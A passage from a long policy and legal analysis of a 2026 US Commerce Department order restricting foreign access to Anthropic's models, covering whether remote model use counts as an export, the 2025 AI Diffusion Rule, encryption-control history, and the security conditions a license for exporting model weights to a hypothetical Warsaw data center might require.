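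Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Similar duties could be license conditions. An agency that wants a license condition can argue for it in the Operating Committee and appeal if it loses, but neither Lutnick nor Anthropic has described any such procedure for these commitments.

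Lutnick warned that Commerce could impose the license requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic may operate as before for as long as the Secretary thinks it should, but it lacks the document a licensed company would have setting out what it may do.

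### Why the other departments had nothing to review

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), was mostly about money and staff and did not mention Anthropic, but committee members asked him about the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. He said that for is-informed letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license.

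Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. Commerce may therefore have had good technical advice, but advice from within Commerce is different from a review by other departments that can disagree with it.

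Kessler's answer is consistent with the 1995 executive order on interagency review, which covers "any export license application" (Federal Register, 1995). An is-informed letter is only an instruction to submit one. ECRA's statement endorsing the order is also limited to license applications.

Anthropic's two public statements mention no license application, and the company had clear reasons to prefer negotiating. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, sets a presumption of denial for every application it requires. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would presumably have had nothing to report about a customer such as a law firm in Toronto. The procedure is designed for a named buyer and would be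 close to useless for a public service with millions of users.

If Anthropic had applied for a license, Defense, Energy and State would have had the right to review the case. But the letter alone stopped the service, and later letters restored it. An administration could do the same to any developer that offers a model over the internet, without the reviewing agencies ever receiving a case to review.

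Lutnick also relied on ECRA's provision on emerging technologies, and Kessler's answer is harder to defend on that ground. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Under the U.S. Code, Lutnick could use it to send a letter only about technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Defense, Energy and State take part in that identification, which must include a public comment period.

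On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in this case and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited the wrong paragraph, but the process they described is in the statute.

Commerce might reply that officials had identified this kind of AI in an earlier exercise, but public comment would have left a record, and the published accounts of the letter and the testimony do not mention one. Commerce could also rely on the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS send a letter without consulting anyone. That rule is much narrower, and a worldwide requirement is hard to fit within it. The emerging-technology provision is broad enough, but Commerce can use it only after the other departments take part.

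An interagency review might have produced the same letter. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the State Department could have warned about how allies would react. Some allied politicians soon called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Reviewers could also have asked whether other models offered the same help. Anthropic's tests suggest that a user in China could have got it from a Chinese model.

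### Is the model controlled technology?

Even with a perfect procedure, the order would be lawful only if export law covered the models, if letting a foreigner use them counted as an export or transfer, and if the legal grounds justified a worldwide requirement.

A license requirement under the military-intelligence rule can cover any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce needed an item to control, but the item did not have to be on the control list. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights fit best. But the weights of Fable 5 stay on servers while the public uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the foreign employees who handle the files. He warns that this could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

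Lutnick put the license requirement on the two models themselves, not just on their weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says that if Commerce meant this literally, it was treating a whole model as controlled technology for the first time. To count as technology, something has to be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. Weights can meet that test because they are needed to use the model, but a whole model can't be the information needed to use itself.

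Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers could be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave someone the information needed to develop controlled hacking software, that answer might need a license, just as an engineer's memo would. This is the best argument for the government because it matches officials' concerns. But it covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick also restricted help with essays and spreadsheets. Rozenshtein says that to justify restricting that help, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from the rest.

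The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, noting that Lutnick's letter did not refer to individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone make. It also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR's exemption for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. That argument looks weak because the public could use the model but could not download it and pass it on.

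In June 2026 the regulations still contained 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, although both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* wrote as if it were already gone. Mayer Brown does not list it among the grounds in Lutnick's letter. The entry would not have helped much, since it covered weights and not the use of a model.

### Is answering a query an export?

The order was hard to reconcile with opinions from 2009 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power or the use of a program over the internet is not an export of software. A third opinion, from January 2011, covered the provider's staff. DeButts (2014) explains that a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' files just by maintaining the cloud servers that store them, but the company may need a license if the employee gets access to other controlled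 technology. Although Lutnick treated foreign engineers and foreign customers alike, under these opinions Anthropic might well need a license for an engineer who can open or copy the weights, but not for a customer who types questions into a chat window.

BIS has not withdrawn this advice and still lists the 2009 and 2011 opinions on its website. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on all three opinions. An advisory opinion is an answer to one company's question, and BIS can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why.

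For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to show a "release" of technology or source code. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 sees even less, since the weights, architecture and code stay hidden.

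Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If a rival can reproduce part of a model from enough of its answers, then selling those answers slowly transfers the technology.

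The *Harvard Law Review* replies with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not bring object code under the rule, it should not bring a model's answers under it either. The comparison is persuasive, though less so for a company that sends millions of queries than for someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet. The risk of distillation is a reason to limit bulk use and investigate suspicious accounts, but not to treat every answer as an export of the model.

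In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not clearly have this power. A bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes want to clarify the law rather than add to it, but it supports the same conclusion as BIS's own opinions. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule on remote use of chips in November.

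If the Act passed, BIS could regulate remote access, but only to an item subject to the EAR, so lawyers would still argue about whether a model or its answers qualify. The Act could also give the reviewing agencies a much larger role. If BIS required licenses for foreign access to a model, the applications would go to Defense, Energy and State as usual, and someone would have to decide how one application could cover millions of customers.

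### Can a rule on military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS can require a license for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain countries' military intelligence. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries in two other groups, such as Iran and North Korea. The risk may be that a listed country's military intelligence service will obtain the item, wherever that service operates, or that someone will use the item to develop, run or maintain certain military equipment that supports such a service.

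The government has a reasonable argument for going beyond the listed countries. A Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Dubai, and a model can't identify its user. Semafor reported that officials also thought some partners that had Mythos 5 were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

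That argument supports checks on customers, and perhaps licenses for certain partners, but it is much harder to apply to everyone. A requirement for all exports to all foreign persons is not a requirement for specific exports in any ordinary sense, and Lutnick did not explain how a nurse in Denmark or a Canadian engineer at Anthropic created an unacceptable risk. If a general possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could use the rule to require a worldwide license for any widely used American software, and the list of countries would have no purpose.

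Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also notes that is-informed letters are not new but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point about extending export law to the mere use of a model.

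Rozenshtein called the legal framework facially plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought control of the weights fitted the law well, but found it far from clear that remote use was an export. The *Harvard Law Review*, which had the letter's text, called its legal backing novel and uncertain. The skeptics have the better case on what Commerce actually ordered. Commerce could probably have required a license for foreign employees with access to the weights, or for named partners due to receive a copy, if it had evidence of a diversion risk in those cases, but to require one for ordinary users abroad it needed to win every disputed point.

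### The lawsuit and what followed

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, and it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws. Legion also argued that the order restricted informational materials, which Congress has protected from some emergency trade controls.

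Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7. No judge ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. Another dispute could easily end without a ruling, because a letter takes effect at once, a lawsuit takes months, and the government can end the dispute by withdrawing the letter.

At the July hearing, members of both parties questioned how BIS was making policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS increasingly made major decisions in private letters to individual companies instead of public rules. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate if it did not want to. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June executive order on AI, although the order's program is voluntary.

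At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6, on the day of the second letter, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not optimal. Such a request creates no license application, so it gives Defense, Energy and State no formal right of review.

Kessler described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. When asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The rule BIS issued in November did not set such standards.

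## Why are weights harder to control than goods?

Even if the Commerce Department had limited its June order to the weights themselves, where its legal case was strongest, it would have been applying a system designed for physical goods to a file. Under that system, officials issue licenses, check items at the border, visit buyers and control the supply of spare parts. Most of this works because a machine can be in only one place at a time.

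### A machine and a file under the same license

A five-axis milling machine can cut complicated parts for aircraft and missiles. If BIS licenses the sale of one to a factory in Brazil, the machine leaves through a port, where customs officers can open the crate and compare the contents with the license. Model weights can leave over a network connection without passing a customs officer. If someone carries them out on a portable drive instead, an officer who finds the drive can't tell what it holds by looking at it.

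An exported machine has a serial number, so if it turns up in a weapons plant in another country, investigators can trace it to the factory that should have it. Copies of a weight file are normally identical, so investigators can't tell from a leaked copy which licensed recipient it came from. A developer could give each recipient a slightly different version, but that would identify the source only after the leak.

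American officials can visit a factory in Brazil to check that an exported machine is there. If it is, nobody else has it. If they visit a data center and find exported model weights on the approved server, they know where one copy is, but there may be others.

BIS treated chips and weights differently for this reason. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies that used a license exception for chip manufacturing had to count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update the records at least every six months. BIS required secure storage for weights but did not require a count. It also cited the "digital nature" of weights as a reason for warning cloud providers about certain foreign customers.

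The supplier of a milling machine keeps some influence after the sale because the machine wears out and needs parts and repairs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exceptions* (2019) covers servicing and replacement parts in their own section. Weights don't wear out, so a recipient that loses its supplier can keep using the model it already has with no decline in performance. It does miss future versions, which matters because models fall behind within months.

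If exporting a machine turns out to be a mistake, the seller may be able to get it back, and will know when it has arrived. Weights can't be returned in this way, because sending back the file only makes another copy and leaves the recipient's copy in place.

### How long does a copy take?

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link transfers that in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

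The largest open models are in this range. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about half a byte each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. The cloud company Lambda gives the actual size as about 1.56 terabytes.

| Connection speed | One terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
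| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 2 minutes |

These times assume that nothing else is using the connection. Real transfers are somewhat slower, and a developer can limit the speed of outgoing traffic. But at full speed, a 10-gigabit link could carry the one-terabyte file about 4,200 times in the 39 days that BIS and the reviewing agencies have for the first stages of a review.

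The speed of a transfer also removes a safeguard that comes with shipping. A milling machine may spend weeks at sea, and officials who learn in that time that the buyer is a front for someone else can try to stop the delivery. With weights, they would have only minutes after the developer starts the transfer.

### Why one leak is enough

Unlike a stolen milling machine, stolen weights can be copied at almost no cost. The thief can give copies to anyone who wants them, and the recipients can do the same. In practice, the conditions in the original license don't bind any of these people.

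This changes how risk builds up across licenses. Suppose, for illustration, that each data center with a licensed copy has a 2 percent chance of losing it in any year, independently of the others. With 20 data centers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent, in one year and about 70 percent over three years. If 20 factories each had one milling machine and the same chance of losing it, they would lose one every two or three years on average, and the other 19 machines would still be under control.

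The reviewing agencies consider applications one at a time, and the twentieth data center may look just as safe as the first. To judge the total risk, an official reading the Brazilian application would need to know how many other copies exist and how well their holders protect them, and little of that information concerns the Brazilian company.

The Brazilian company also can't prove that it has deleted the weights when its license ends. It could destroy the drives in front of an inspector, but that proves only that those drives are gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the original whether anyone has copied it. Complete server records would help, but the company keeps those records, so an inspector would have to trust that nothing was missing.

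If someone steals weights from a server in California, the theft bypasses licensing, because Defense, Energy and State have no application to review. Prosecutors may be able to charge the thief with an illegal export, but a conviction won't recover the weights. Licensing can reduce the risk of theft indirectly, by keeping copies out of badly protected data centers or making good security a condition of approval. It does little to protect the copies a developer keeps in the United States, which may be the most valuable to a thief.

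### Publication and rival models

A foreign user who can't get one developer's weights may be able to download another's. Publication takes weights outside the EAR, and Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, or withdraw the model. Safeguards hardly hindered the institute's tests of recent open models.

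The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads. American officials could not have prevented most of these downloads through license review, because a Chinese company doesn't normally need their permission to publish its own model.

How much a license can still protect therefore depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running record of the gap, the best open model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Other measurements from 2026 are similar:

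| Tester | Published | What they measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, as reported by the National Law Review | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

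A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious level of attack in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

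Denying a license for a leading closed model can still keep something valuable from a foreign user, but perhaps only for about half a year. That could be long enough for software companies to find and fix many of the flaws the model can exploit. The delay would be less useful against a danger that takes years to prepare for. The review can take 90 days, and an open model may close part of the gap in that time.

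Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide what to control. Officials can judge a model by what it adds to the abilities adversaries can already get elsewhere, or they can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. BIS took roughly the first approach in 2025, when it excluded from controls closed models that were no more advanced than the best published one. Hoefer argues for the second because nobody can "un-export" an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late.

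That is a good reason to control a new model before officials fully understand it, but it hardly justifies keeping the controls once an equally capable model is free to download.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation can give a rival some of a closed model's abilities without transferring the weights, so a license requirement for the weights does not stop it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission.

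In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article adds that American developers are also accused of using other people's data without permission. By October the total was at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, a technology and national security think tank. Anthropic attributed about 28.8 million of them to operators connected with Alibaba, over roughly six weeks in April, May and June, an average of about 640,000 a day.

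These are Anthropic's figures, but American security agencies have reached a similar conclusion. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

SCSP acknowledges real Chinese advances in engineering and warns that benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation, so it is hard to say how much distillation has helped. A company that distills a model gets only an imitation, and still needs its own computers and engineers to train it. Distillation is therefore slower and less complete than stealing the weights, but it can happen wherever a developer sells access to its model.

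### What happened with encryption

The closest precedent is encryption software, which is also easy to copy and useful to both banks and spies. Until 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition because it could hide foreign messages from American intelligence. Companies could export weaker products more freely, typically with 40-bit keys, which allow only about a trillion combinations. Some therefore sold a weaker version abroad than at home.

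Export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The State Department also made decisions that were hard to defend, such as letting people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but not letting the engineer Philip Karn export a disk with the same code.

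Karn lost his challenge in a trial court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley, won his challenge before a panel of federal appeals judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that requiring a license to publish it was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code as speech, then returned the case to the trial court to consider the new rules.

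Hoefer writes that the debates following these lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. This fairly describes government practice, but the courts never finally decided when the government can stop someone from publishing code. Developers would probably have a weaker free-speech claim for weights than for source code. The judges protected source code because people read it to understand how a program works, and nobody reads weights that way. A researcher who published weights alongside a paper would have a better claim than a company that sold them secretly to one customer.

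The Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption in 1996 and gradually stopped requiring a license for most of it. In January 2000, it let companies export many products to most of the world after a single technical review. Later that year, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) eased the rules for close allies. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced many of the remaining reviews with self-classification and regular reports.

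Companies can now export many ordinary encryption products immediately. For some sensitive products, they must first send a classification request to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They can then ship to a list of friendly countries at once but must wait 30 days to ship elsewhere, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*. BIS also requires sales reports twice a year for certain products. It gives free apps posted online as a common example of encryption outside the Export Administration Regulations, although a company may have to finish classifying its product first.

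BIS has also kept a separate definition of export for encryption code. Under that definition, just making code that is still controlled available online to people abroad can count as an export. The government could write a similar definition for weights if it wanted to regulate their publication, but it would have to expect lawsuits like Bernstein's.

Encryption was harder to contain than frontier weights are today, because a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, while producing new frontier weights takes thousands of chips and months of training. This is a reason to expect controls on weights to work better than controls on encryption did, at least until open models catch up.

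The later system of exceptions and reports for encryption is a less reassuring precedent. It gives officials useful information about who is buying encryption, and that information can arrive months late because they have accepted that strong encryption is available everywhere. If they were worried that a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen, a sales report six months later would not be much use.

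### When an encrypted transfer is not an export

Sending or storing weights abroad also need not count as an export if the file is properly encrypted. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, the file must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, or between the secure networks they use in their own countries. The encryption must meet the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or be at least as effective. Data that only passes through a country on its way across the internet does not count as stored there.

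A developer can keep an encrypted backup on a foreign cloud company's servers because the sender and the recipient can be the same person. Even if the company's staff can access the encrypted file, BIS does not treat that as a release.

If the developer sends the encrypted file to the Brazilian company, it still needs authorization to hand over the key. The control then depends on the key, which is much smaller than the file (a common type is only 32 bytes long). The developer can send the file early and hold back the key until BIS approves the license. Until then, the company can't use the weights, just as it couldn't use a milling machine in a locked crate. Once the company decrypts them, the weights again pose all the problems of copying.

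### Is there still a chokepoint?

In a commentary on the June order, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track goods by serial number, assess the buildings that store them and visit the buyer. The institute argues that none of this is possible with a model offered as a cloud service, and that an American user could pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

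This is a strong criticism of the order to Anthropic, which covered ordinary users worldwide, but it is less convincing as an argument against licensing weights. The weights behind a cloud service sit in particular data centers, which officials can inspect. Very few organizations hold the weights of a leading closed model, mainly the developer and the cloud companies that run it. The government could identify all of them, which it could never have done with everyone who had a copy of PGP.

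Running the weights also takes computers, which can't be copied as the weights can. Lambda used 16 specialized chips to run a single copy of Kimi K3, and Hyperstack, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more. Training a rival model takes far more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

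Chip scarcity limits some uses of a stolen model more than others. A government that wants to run thousands of copies, or train a successor, needs a large data center. A criminal group that wants help with one cyberattack may need only one copy, and many companies and universities can obtain 16 chips. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

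People evade chip controls too. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. But a smuggler who gets one shipment of chips through has to take the same risk again to get more.

BIS has focused on this part of the problem. Its November 2026 rule requires a license for certain advanced computing items going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to the National Law Review. Defense, Energy and State might therefore review an application for the chips in the Brazilian data center, but not one for the weights to be run on them, unless BIS had sent the developer a letter.

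## What conditions would a license for weights need?

Nobody can recall a copied file, so the departments would have to arrange most of its protection before it left the country, which they could do through license conditions. License files are confidential and no license for frontier weights is public, so the application below is invented, but many of its conditions come from the security requirements BIS wrote into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

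### An application for a data center near Warsaw

Suppose a developer in Seattle wants to run Alder, the invented closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, in a data center near Warsaw. Alder's weights take up one terabyte. A Polish cloud company owns the site, and the customers would be Polish banks and hospitals that want fast answers and would like to keep their data in the country. Suppose also that BIS has restored its list entry for weights but dropped the presumption of denial that applied in 2025 to companies from Poland and other countries outside the partner destinations.

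The developer files through SNAP-R. A standard application names the parties, the item, the destination and the use, which may be enough for a milling machine. For Alder, the reviewers would also need to know:

- how much computation went into training, what the model can do with its safeguards on and off, and how far ahead of the best open model it is
- who owns the cloud company, who lends it money, and who its other customers are
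- how the site protects its machines, and who last inspected it
- how many copies there would be, who could open them, and what would happen to them when the license ended

In 2025, BIS wanted some of this from data centers that applied for approved status, which would have let them receive advanced chips without a separate license each time. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, a company like the Polish one would have had to list its current and potential customers, describe any business with the governments or militaries of arms-embargoed countries, and report most investments from those countries.

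### What would each department ask?

No department has published the questions it would ask about weights, but Kim's account of the departments' outlooks gives a fair idea of them.

The Defense Department would want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from the building where they are stored, and what the Chinese or Russian military could do with them. It might already have some relevant information from the government's voluntary cyber tests.

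Energy would concentrate on nuclear weapons. It would need to know how much Alder helps a weapons designer without its safeguards, which a thief would probably remove. Energy could also judge whether a free model is nearly as good, as it was supposed to under the 2025 rule.

State would ask whether the Polish police or a court could seize the machines, and whether Polish export law would stop the company from sending a copy to a third country. State might also seek a promise from the Polish government. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security offered to raise a country's allocation of advanced chips by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips, and a similar bargain could work for weights.

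Commerce would check who owns the cloud company and which conditions it could afford to meet. It should also ask why the weights have to be in Poland. The developer could answer Polish customers' queries from an American-owned data center in Germany. If the banks only want speed, this arrangement may be good enough, and there would be one fewer foreign site to protect. If the hospitals' contracts forbid sending patient data abroad, the developer has a better reason to move the weights.

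Suppose the answers satisfy everyone except Defense, which stops the review clock by asking for an independent assessment of the Warsaw site.

### How much security is enough?

Security that stops a criminal may not stop an intelligence service, so the assessor needs to know which attackers to plan for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protection against increasingly capable attackers. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For each one, the researchers estimated whether attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded national operations could carry it out. Nobody has a large record of stolen frontier models to check these expert estimates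 against.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their nonprofit task force, whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft acknowledges that some of its requirements depart significantly from standard practice.

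A license that required SL5 today would therefore amount to a denial. It would also defeat the purpose of the Warsaw transfer. The draft allows no connection between the protected network and outside networks, so a Polish bank could not send Alder a question.

In 2025, BIS based its security requirements on FedRAMP High rather than RAND's levels. FedRAMP High is the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and BIS added requirements for AI. The combined requirements are demanding by commercial standards, but it is hard to say whether they would stop a government determined to steal a particular model's weights. The departments could reasonably accept them for a model that is a few months ahead of freely available models. Until better protection exists, they should probably refuse foreign storage of any model that would give a hostile military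 a large and lasting advantage.

A rival might also want the know-how behind a model, which protecting the weights file doesn't secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same kind of security levels to this know-how and finds 44 ways to attack it. RAND points out that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas a developer can keep weights in one place. Engineers who travel to Warsaw to install Alder will have this knowledge, so the license should also cover what they may explain to the Polish staff.

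### Before the file leaves

The simplest condition is that the developer can't send the weights until an outside assessor has inspected the data center and sent BIS results showing that it is secure.

The 2025 requirements show what the assessor might look for. They included a way to detect hardware tampering, no windows around the core server area, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An organization accredited under the FedRAMP program had to attest each year that the site met the main security standard. BIS gave data centers until January 15, 2026, to comply, eight months after the deadline for exporters to comply with the rest of the rule. But it stopped enforcing the rule before either date, so nobody knows how many sites would have passed or whether passing would have prevented thefts.

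A site can also satisfy every item on a checklist and still be easy to steal from. The departments could ask for a rehearsal where the developer sends a meaningless one-terabyte file and hires people to try to steal it. This would be a better test than paperwork, although hired testers would have much less time and money than an intelligence service.

Staff vetting can also start before the transfer. In 2025 BIS wanted data centers to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also wanted extra checks on people who had worked for companies based in those places. These measures would catch an obvious risk, but a Polish technician with large gambling debts and no foreign employment would pass.

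For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would let only people in the highest of five vetting tiers enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and would require two of them to be present at all times. Two people would also have to authorize any operation on the weights. The draft does not settle whether private employers can vet people well enough without government help. For the Warsaw site, State could ask whether the Polish authorities would do the vetting.

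### Keeping the file encrypted

The developer could encrypt Alder in Seattle, send the file to Warsaw and keep the keys. Whenever the machines in Warsaw started up, they would need a key from the developer's server. Before sending one, the developer could require remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret built into its hardware to sign a record of its identity and the software it is running. If the record was wrong, or the developer suspected a theft, the server would send no key and the encrypted copy would be useless.

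Encryption protects the weights well while the file is in storage. But once a machine has decrypted them to run the model, an intruder who controlled that machine could copy them from its memory without the key.

Some chips offer a partial solution, known as confidential computing. Ideally, the weights would arrive encrypted, only the AI chip would decrypt them, and the chip would encrypt any data before passing it to the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial chips did not yet meet their requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depended on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code.

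A more serious problem for the Warsaw application is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. The Polish company would have the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to open them. Existing chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Researchers have proposed designs that would help, but new security features take years to reach the market. Encrypting the weights while they are in use is worth requiring because it makes theft harder, but the evidence doesn't support approving a transfer based on that protection alone.

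### Copies, connections and logs

The license could allow one running copy and one encrypted backup, both in a named building. In 2025 BIS let approved data centers store covered weights only at sites in partner countries or, in most other countries, at sites that a company from a partner country owned or operated. Poland was not a partner country, so a Polish-owned site near Warsaw would not have qualified.

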